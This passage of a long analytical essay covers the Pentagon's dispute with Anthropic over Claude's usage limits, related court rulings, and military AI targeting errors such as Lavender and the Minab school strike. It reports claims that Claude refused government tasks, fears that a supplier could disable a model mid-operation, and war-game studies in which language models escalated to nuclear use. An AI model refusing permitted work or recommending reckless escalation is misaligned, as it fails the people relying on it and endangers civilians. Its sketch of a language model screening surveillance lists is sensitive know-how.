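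Some officials still prefer the public product for other work. One told Vincent they could do as much in 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which offers commercial models for unclassified work, didn't let this official build agents or connect the model to an inbox. The difference came from missing features, since the official did not complain about refusals. But the missing features give staff a reason to take work home, where the public model's guardrails would apply again.

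### Whether a military can trust a supplier that can refuse

A company can enforce its limits if it can see how a military uses its model and can block requests. Those abilities would worry a commander, because the company might block a request during a battle. In a March 2026 memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He described the model as a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

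Anthropic gave evidence in court that it could not see prompts, change a deployed model or switch one off. The government did not rebut this evidence, and it backed away from its claim that the company had secret access. This was a good defence against the charge of sabotage, but Anthropic was also admitting that, apart from any refusals that remained in the model, the two limits it had fought for depended on the Pentagon keeping its word.

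The D.C. Circuit considered the model's refusals enough to justify distrust. Its majority noted that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". The refusals the CDC encountered seem to be among these occasions, but they came from the commercial model, so they are weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a war. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an ongoing military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

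Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the majority's reasoning would apply to a great many suppliers. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from the technology trade association CCIA, quotes her objection that the majority's reading makes a contractor a security risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. A supplier could avoid that label by writing limits it cannot enforce, or by dropping them. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

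The Pentagon's worry is reasonable even if the company has no hostile intentions. A classifier for autonomous weapons could wrongly flag an urgent request to reroute armed drones as forbidden. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Few commanders would accept that during an attack, but without some such arrangement, the only options are a limit with no exceptions and one that the military can waive for itself.

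In this light, it is puzzling that the Pentagon signed OpenAI's agreement. By its own account, OpenAI can update classifiers while the Pentagon is using the model, which gives it more power to interfere than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. The Pentagon may have cared mainly about who decides which operations are acceptable, and OpenAI had accepted any lawful use. Hegseth complained that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", according to the ruling quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

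Another explanation is that OpenAI's controls are weaker than it suggests. Amodei told his staff that the controls were "safety theater", although he had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI. Both explanations may be partly right. It would help to know whether OpenAI has ever blocked a request on the classified network that the Pentagon considered lawful, but the details of any such case would probably be classified.

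The Pentagon has since reduced its dependence on any one company's decisions. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that the priority was now "to get multiple models", mainly because the lead in AI changes so often. Having several models also means that if OpenAI's classifiers block a request, an officer with access to Grok can try it there.

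## What happens when a supplier refuses: Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

A military with several AI suppliers can turn to another when one refuses. Google gave up its part in Project Maven in 2018, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025, and Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026. These cases give some idea of how quickly and at what cost a state can replace a supplier, although only Anthropic's dispute was mainly about a language model.

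### Google and Project Maven

In Maven, Google helped the Pentagon's software recognise objects in drone footage. Most of its employees learned about the work in early 2018, from colleagues and then from the press. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking Google to leave the project, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019.

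Google therefore refused only future work, which gave the Pentagon about nine months to find a replacement. By the end of 2019, news reports named Palantir as the successor. The military seems to have kept using Maven in the meantime, and its forces in Syria used one of the project's programs in a 2019 raid. Google employed some of the world's best computer-vision researchers, so Maven may have improved more slowly without them, but nobody outside the project can measure that.

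Google told staff that the contract was worth about $9 million, though managers hoped the work would eventually bring in up to $250 million a year, according to internal emails that The Intercept obtained. In October 2018 Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said the work might conflict with its new AI principles and that it lacked some of the necessary security certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

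Those principles, which Google had published in June 2018, ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", but allowed other military work such as cybersecurity and training. Google deleted both pledges on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, said that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Google signed a new Pentagon contract that July.

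Google's pledges lasted less than seven years, and the company could drop them without anyone's permission. They did keep Google, one of the leading AI companies, out of some military work during that time. But the Pentagon kept the capability without Google, which eventually became a supplier again.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's main agency for intercepting communications. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that the unit was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Unnamed sources in the unit told the journalists that officers had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes in Gaza. The journalists also relied on leaked Microsoft documents.

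In May of that year, Microsoft announced that a review of its Israeli work had found no evidence of the military using its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August report, it hired a law firm to look again. The new review used Microsoft's own accounts, emails and internal documents rather than the unit's data, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. Those records supported parts of the August report, including the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

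On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, because it does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings, as much as 8,000 terabytes of data, out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said that the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud.

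An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that Microsoft's decision had not damaged the military's capabilities. An official would probably say that even if it had, but the claim is plausible because moving stored audio between large cloud companies is fairly routine. Losing the AI services may have caused more trouble, since a unit with millions of recordings needs some way to transcribe and search them. What replaced those services isn't publicly known. Microsoft probably lost little business, because it kept its other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity.

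Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance had little effect until journalists found a violation. But a supplier can see how much its customers store and which services they pay for without reading their files. Thousands of terabytes of audio would stand out on a bill, so Microsoft could perhaps have asked questions sooner without breaking its privacy promise.

### Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon

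Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in autumn 2025, when they discussed expanding the Pentagon's use of Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon said that Anthropic would have to drop every usage restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

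Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December to 4 March. In the emails, Amodei argued largely on technical grounds. On 15 January he wrote that his proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

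Besides citing reliability, Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A more reliable Claude might have settled the argument about weapons, but it would have made mass surveillance more effective, and Anthropic would presumably still have objected to that.

Michael thought Anthropic was claiming a place in the chain of command because, by his account, its leaders had described a real-time phone call for exceptions at a meeting on 4 December. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in San Francisco, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the usage policy. Anthropic may well have meant the phone call as a concession, since it would have allowed something that the contract otherwise banned.

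Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses in democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Michael and Amodei both complained about the "noise".

### Claude and the capture of Nicolás Maduro

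On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. News reports later said the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir's software. Claude's role is not public, and a raid by soldiers would not obviously have broken either of Anthropic's two limits.

The operation became important to the dispute because of a conversation afterwards. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. The question left Michael with "material doubts" about whether the company might make Claude stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and also gave the court media reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir about the Maduro operation.

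There is little evidence that Anthropic tried to interfere. Lin noted that the government's record did not show whether the executive was asking about Claude's competence, the law or the morality of the operation. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before the Pentagon punished Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection.

Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so asking a contractor was one of the few ways it could find out whether anyone was breaking the contract. A commander might still take such a question as a warning that the company could refuse next time. If the Pentagon treats questions as a threat, a supplier has good reason to stop asking them, and a written limit then depends even more on the customer's honesty.

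### The case for the Pentagon

Commanders have to know before an operation which of their tools will work, so the Pentagon's argument doesn't depend on Anthropic having bad intentions. They can test a model in advance, but a war will produce requests that nobody thought to test. If Claude refused one, the officer using it might not have time to find another model. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges who later ruled for the Pentagon called this a "deeply sobering prospect".

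Anthropic's description of its training would also make a military customer uneasy. The D.C. Circuit quoted Amodei's explanation that the training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". A general might admire those values and still not want Claude to refuse a lawful order because of them. The Pentagon could keep using an old version that has passed every test, but it would soon fall behind opponents using newer models.

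Contractors had built Claude into products for the Pentagon, so a limit that Anthropic negotiated could also apply to systems whose users had never heard of the limit. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a company is free to criticise the government or decline its business, but that the courts must consider what the military needs from a "mission-critical AI provider". He wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

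These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. They are a weaker explanation for why Hegseth tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic at all.

### Two opposed threats

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described the meeting in court, and the government has not disputed her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude.

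Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, which keeps a supplier out of sensitive government systems. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits.

The two threats are hard to reconcile as judgments about Claude, because one implies that it is too risky to use and the other that the Pentagon needs it. They make more sense as bargaining, since either would have ended Anthropic's say over how the Pentagon used the model. A military can also depend on a tool while distrusting its maker. But officials who really feared that Anthropic would sabotage Claude would hardly want to force the company to keep supplying it, and this counted heavily against the government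 in Lin's court.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help.

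A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred the military's contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would prevent a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails. He also said Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months.

The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, in which he described the company's threat level as "unacceptable". Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, thanked him for being fast, and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the letter designating it a risk the same day.

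Michael may have sincerely wanted a deal that Hegseth had already decided against. Lin thought that the government had been negotiating in private while preparing to punish Anthropic publicly, and that it would plausibly have made a quiet deal afterward. Either way, the email makes it hard to believe that Michael considered Anthropic a likely saboteur.

### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

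OpenAI signed its agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February, the day of the Pentagon's deadline. The new models took longer to put into use, presumably because they needed the same kind of testing as Claude. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its organisations 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

Accounts differ on when Maven stopped using Claude. Michael said in September that it had stopped months earlier and that the rest of the classified work would follow by October. The BBC reported in October that Claude was still in Maven after the target date. Michael had an interest in making the change sound easy, but both accounts could be roughly right if the main tools had moved while some older functions had not. The replacement took a few months by Michael's account and more than seven by the BBC's.

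Michael reported a preference for ChatGPT among Maven's users, but that doesn't show that the replacements are as accurate as Claude. A better test would compare the mistakes and speed of Claude and its replacements on the same intelligence material, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published one. The replacements may be just as good at summarising reports and answering questions, which several companies' models can do.

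The government was less willing to go without Anthropic where it had no close substitute. On 7 April the company announced a programme to use Mythos, its most capable model at the time, to find and fix security flaws in software. Ten days later, Amodei discussed working together on Mythos with senior White House officials. According to news reports in the court record, NASA and the Pentagon's own NSA began using the model around the same time. A supplier's refusal evidently matters more when its product is clearly ahead, though Anthropic was offering Mythos for defensive work and so had no need to refuse.

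### What the dispute cost, and what came out

Anthropic told the court that the full ban could cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100% and cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. These were forecasts from a party to the case, and Lin suspended most of the measures on 26 March, less than a month after they began. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with doubts or fears about staying with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. According to Reuters, Anthropic still says the designation has cost it billions in lost business.

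The ban took effect so quickly that it disrupted work at government agencies and their contractors. Within about a week, the Treasury removed Claude from its systems, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it, and the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work involving Anthropic's models. Trade associations told the court that their members faced "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" and would have to rebuild some of their products. The associations were supporting Anthropic in the case, but removing a widely used model in a few days was bound to cause some disruption.

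The lawsuit also revealed information that neither side would normally have published. The Pentagon's terms for Claude were looser than the public ones, and Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon was following them. The two negotiators' emails also became public. Google and Microsoft, by contrast, never had to show outsiders how they had enforced their rules.

Publicity may also have affected the replacement agreement. OpenAI and the Pentagon added their clause on domestic surveillance on 2 March, after critics had compared OpenAI's terms with those Anthropic had insisted on. Anthropic lost the contract, but its refusal probably left Americans with slightly stronger written protection than they would have had if OpenAI had signed without public scrutiny.

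### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk twice, under different laws. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its appeal brief that it had to challenge each in a different court. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September.

| | Lin, in San Francisco | The D.C. Circuit's majority |
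|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
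| Measures under review | The designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Anthropic's chance to respond | Should have come before the measures | Could come afterwards |
| Result | Anthropic won on almost every claim | The exclusion stands |

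The wording of the laws explains much of the difference. Lin applied a definition that required an adversary. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions gave foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples, and an American company that openly negotiates its contract terms fits poorly with those examples. The 2018 law covers risks from "any person", which can include a friendly supplier. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

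The D.C. Circuit's majority also read "manipulate" broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took it to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, as CCIA explains, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model, and denies a function whenever the training makes Claude refuse. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that they were irrelevant.

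Taken literally, the definition would also cover a company that sold the Pentagon a drone programmed not to fly near civilian airports. But the law also requires the Secretary to find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude. Lin, who reviewed the same decision under the 2010 law, found nothing in the record to show which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered.

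### Why the judges disagreed about free speech

The two courts also disagreed over the First Amendment, which forbids the government from punishing people for protected speech. Both agreed that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected, but they disagreed about whether it had caused the punishment. The difference in statutes cannot explain this disagreement.

Lin relied heavily on the government's words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. Anthropic's terms had always included the two disputed limits, yet the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret security clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a concern about supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

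The government also conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it did not trust the company. It added that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of the contract. Lin inferred from this that accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have protected Anthropic, which weakens the claim that its refusal was the real cause.

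The D.C. Circuit's majority drew the opposite conclusion from the timing. In the passage that Reason reproduces, Katsas pointed out that the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract in July 2025 even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. Negotiations also continued after Amodei's January essay. The Pentagon acted only after he refused its term, so Katsas concluded that the refusal was the cause.

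The timing can't really settle this, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both his final refusal and a public criticism. Hegseth's private threat two days earlier supports Katsas, since it depended on whether Anthropic accepted the term. The breadth of the measures supports Lin, because a refusal gives the Pentagon a reason to buy from someone else but doesn't explain a ban on unrelated business between Anthropic and thousands of contractors. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit reviewed was narrower than the measures before Lin, so the refusal could explain the exclusion, and anger at the criticism could explain the other measures.

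The courts also differed in how much they deferred to the Pentagon. In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, because it did not want to manage the military's AI supply during a war. It called the harm to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in a case summary on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but thought the government's own emails and public posts contradicted its explanation.

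At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao seemed most worried that Claude was unpredictable. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That worry applies equally to the models that replaced Claude, as the government had conceded. The difference was that Anthropic had said openly which uses it would not allow.

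### The dissent and the request for rehearing

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law did not cover Anthropic, so she did not need to rule on free speech. According to the Clearinghouse summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the law's definition of a supply chain risk, but this appears to be a mistake. She says the opposite in the passages that CCIA and Bot Mutiny quote from her opinion, and Reason also reports that she found the exclusion unauthorised.

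Henderson took "manipulate" to mean deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception, because the law lists it after sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions. The legislative history also suggested to her that the law was aimed at "nefarious actors". An openly negotiated limit is not deceptive, and she concluded that the law was not meant for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The word "maliciously" could help either side, since Congress attached it to one item on the list but not to "manipulate".

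She also wrote that, under the majority's reading, the company that took Anthropic's place would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". This may be slightly overstated, because the Pentagon has signed contracts that contain some limits, including OpenAI's. But a supplier that wanted to add a limit later, or enforce one in a way the Pentagon disliked, would now have to consider what happened to Anthropic.

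On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It warned that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supports Henderson's reading, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own statements describe a narrower set of threats.

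The full court had not decided whether to take the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings for the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but the panel's split and the importance of the question also make a rehearing plausible.

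The government's appeal against Lin's March order had been on hold in a different appeals court because both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. For now, Lin's order protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its unrelated dealings with defence contractors, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems.

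## Why unreliable tools can still be dangerous

Two of the judges who ruled against Anthropic worried that Claude was too unpredictable for a military to depend on. Other people find such unreliability reassuring. They think armies and police forces won't adopt unreliable tools, and won't do much harm with them if they do, so guardrails have little to prevent. Language models invent facts and misread documents, and vision programs mistake one object for another. An army that acts on these mistakes wastes missiles and may hit its own soldiers, and a police force that does so pursues the wrong people while the ones it wants go free.

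Errors mainly deter users who suffer the consequences, as the crews of some weapons do. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captured "less than half of the targets" because of camouflage. A crew whose survival depends on hitting a tank therefore has every reason to keep steering the drone by hand. But in targeting and surveillance, errors often harm people other than the user.

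### Tools that armies adopted despite their errors

Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon figures showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The vision programs have probably improved since then, but the Pentagon was already relying on Maven when it was this inaccurate.

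Much of the appeal of unreliable tools is their speed. An analyst who identifies 84% of objects correctly but has time for only a tenth of the footage gets about eight objects right in every hundred. A program that is right 60% of the time but processes all the footage gets 60 right, though someone has to catch its 40 mistakes.

The Israeli army accepted known errors in Gaza, if the officers who described its methods are right. In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* described a program that had listed up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, whom the army might then bomb along with their homes. The journalist Yuval Abraham had spoken to six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets, according to Common Dreams. The army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why the program had listed someone. In a passage that Longreads (2024)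 reproduces, one source described spending about 20 seconds on each person, just to make sure the target was male.

Abraham's sources said the army had checked a sample of the people Lavender had flagged and found that about 10% were mistakes. These included police officers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been flagged wrongly, though the sample may not have been typical. The army did not strike everyone on the list, so this figure is not a count of deaths.

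The 10% error rate also leaves out many of the people at risk. The Conversation explains that another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when someone Lavender had marked came home, often to their family. If a strike killed a militant's children along with him, their deaths would not count toward that rate.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a database can produce a ranking and officers can ignore a rule that requires them to check it. They conflict over what officers did in practice, and nobody outside the military has been able to inspect the records. Six people described the same practice, which is fairly strong evidence that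 it happened but weaker evidence for the exact figures.

A companion system, Gospel, picks out buildings rather than people. One former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". Neither system is a language model, but their use is evidence against the idea that armies avoid faulty tools.

### AI and the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

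The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact" (The Korea Times, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026), so the strike was probably not a stray missile aimed at the Revolutionary Guard base next door. The mission also found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target (Lotz, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, 2026).

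The US government did not answer the mission's questions and has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its own investigation, so most of what is known about AI's role comes from anonymous officials.

Their accounts agree that the target data was outdated. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that Central Command officers had created the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once belonged to the naval base. According to Just Security, it became physically separate between 2013 and 2016, with a fence, bright paint and playgrounds. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst flagged the changes in 2019 but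 the note never reached the targeting system.

This error did not require AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who blamed the people who compiled the target lists. In *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), a former senior defence official also warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved. The official would have been surprised if the site had not already been on a list, because the United States had spent decades planning for war with Iran.

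Later reporting suggested that the software played a larger part. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, EconoTimes reports. The error apparently came from an outdated label in an official database, not from Maven misreading anything. Maven's recommendation may have made the old information look more current. A test of Maven's accuracy would not have caught the error unless somebody had also checked the database.

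Other sources described people ignoring the software. Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings that the intelligence needed checking, and that commanders bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). One source added that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the school, but that its findings never reached the database. If both reports are right, staff trusted the software's target recommendations while commanders disregarded its warnings. Pressure to strike quickly explains this better than a general trust in machines.

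Claude's role is even less clear. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), it helped Central Command identify targets, assess intelligence and simulate battles. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents for Maven. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports critics' claims that overreliance on AI caused targeting errors and civilian deaths in Iran. That is plausible for the campaign as a whole, but no public evidence connects anything Claude wrote to the school.

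A guardrail that kept Claude out of targeting would therefore not have corrected the record. It might have slowed the planning enough for someone to check again, but the school seems to have been on the list already, and the commanders were in a hurry regardless of the software they used.

### Why most alarms can be false

Mistakes in surveillance follow a different pattern, because a security service can search a whole population for a few people. Suppose the service wants to find 1,000 people in a country of 10 million. Its program flags 99% of them, but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,999,000. The resulting list has 990 people the service wants and 99,990 it doesn't, so only about 1% of the names are correct.

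A program's success rate in one place can mislead in another where the people it seeks are rarer. The Israeli military estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 fighters in Gaza, which had some 2.3 million residents. If 90% of Lavender's 37,000 names were right, the program wrongly flagged about one in 600 of the other residents. If a program with that rate of false alarms searched for 1,000 people among 10 million, about 94% of the names on its list would be wrong.

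The list of 100,980 people is almost useless to a detective who needs evidence that will stand up in court. A detective who could investigate 100 of them in a year would find about one real target, and a judge would be right to refuse a warrant to search someone with a 1% chance of being one.

A state that is content to intimidate people can still use the list. It could send police to a hundred thousand homes, or quietly keep everyone on the list out of government jobs. Punishing so many innocent people would not remove the deterrent, because in this example becoming an organiser raises the chance of being flagged from 1% to 99%. Innocent people on the list may also become more cautious, since they can't tell what put them there.

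Intimidation needs some accuracy. If the program chose names at random, staying quiet would protect nobody, and people would have less reason to obey. But frightening a population takes far less accuracy than a fair trial requires.

The service could also use the list as a first filter and have a language model read the file of each person flagged. At the speeds Anthropic's testers reported, 126 analysts would take about a year to read those files, while a thousand copies of a Claude model would take less than a day.

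If the second check were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave about 980 real targets in a list of roughly 2,000. The actual result would probably be worse, because both programs would use the same records. Still, a guardrail that kept the service from using a language model would make the second check much harder, even if the first program came from somewhere else.

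### People who check a machine's answer

Armies and police forces usually reply that a person checks each result. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, then could change their answer after receiving advice attributed to a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were more likely to trust it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

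The participants were members of the public, so the results may not apply to trained officers. But many officers have probably taken a short course on AI without building a model, which may put them in the group that knows a little about AI and trusts it too much.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) suggests how large the effect can be. In its experiment, students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid and some without. Students without the aid responded correctly to about 97% of a set of events. When the aid failed to mention those same events, students who had it responded correctly to about 59%. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

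Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to military targeting in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one from memory and decide whether to strike it. A robot then gave its opinion. Its advice was random, and participants knew it could be wrong. They still reversed most of their decisions when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

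These participants had no lawyer, no second source and only a moment to look, whereas a real targeting team should have the help and time it needs. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to careful targeting, but a better one to a 20-second check of a name on a list.

Language models raise a further problem because they can suggest what to do as well as identify what is in a picture. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the choices of 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of language models simulating teams in the same position. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but they could be more aggressive, and their choices changed considerably with the details of the scenario.

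In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) set newer models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games.

Nobody is known to have put a language model in charge of a nuclear crisis, and the rules of a war game affect how its players behave. The more realistic danger is that an officer with little time asks a model for three options and picks the first. If the model tends to recommend escalation, the officer may become more likely to escalate without noticing.

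### Human review, testing and more accurate strikes

Defenders of military AI have some good arguments, but human approval does not always protect civilians. Cooper said in March that people "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. A person probably did make the final decision at Minab, as David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes, but that did not save the school.

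A reviewer can catch a mistake only with time and with information that the software lacks. Albergotti says reviewers would normally have looked over the Minab target in the last day or two before the strike. Unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones, they had little reason to doubt the label. Specialists in civilian harm might have asked different questions, but they did not assess the site. EconoTimes reports that Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

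The Israeli and US militaries could have checked targets more carefully. A hundred officers could have spent half an hour on each of Lavender's 37,000 names in a little over three weeks of eight-hour days. In one working day, about 63 people could have spent half an hour on each of the 1,000 targets that the US military struck on its first day in Iran. Many targets need much longer, and trained analysts are scarce in a war, but these are small numbers for armies of this size. How much review a target gets seems to depend mostly on how much commanders care about mistakes.

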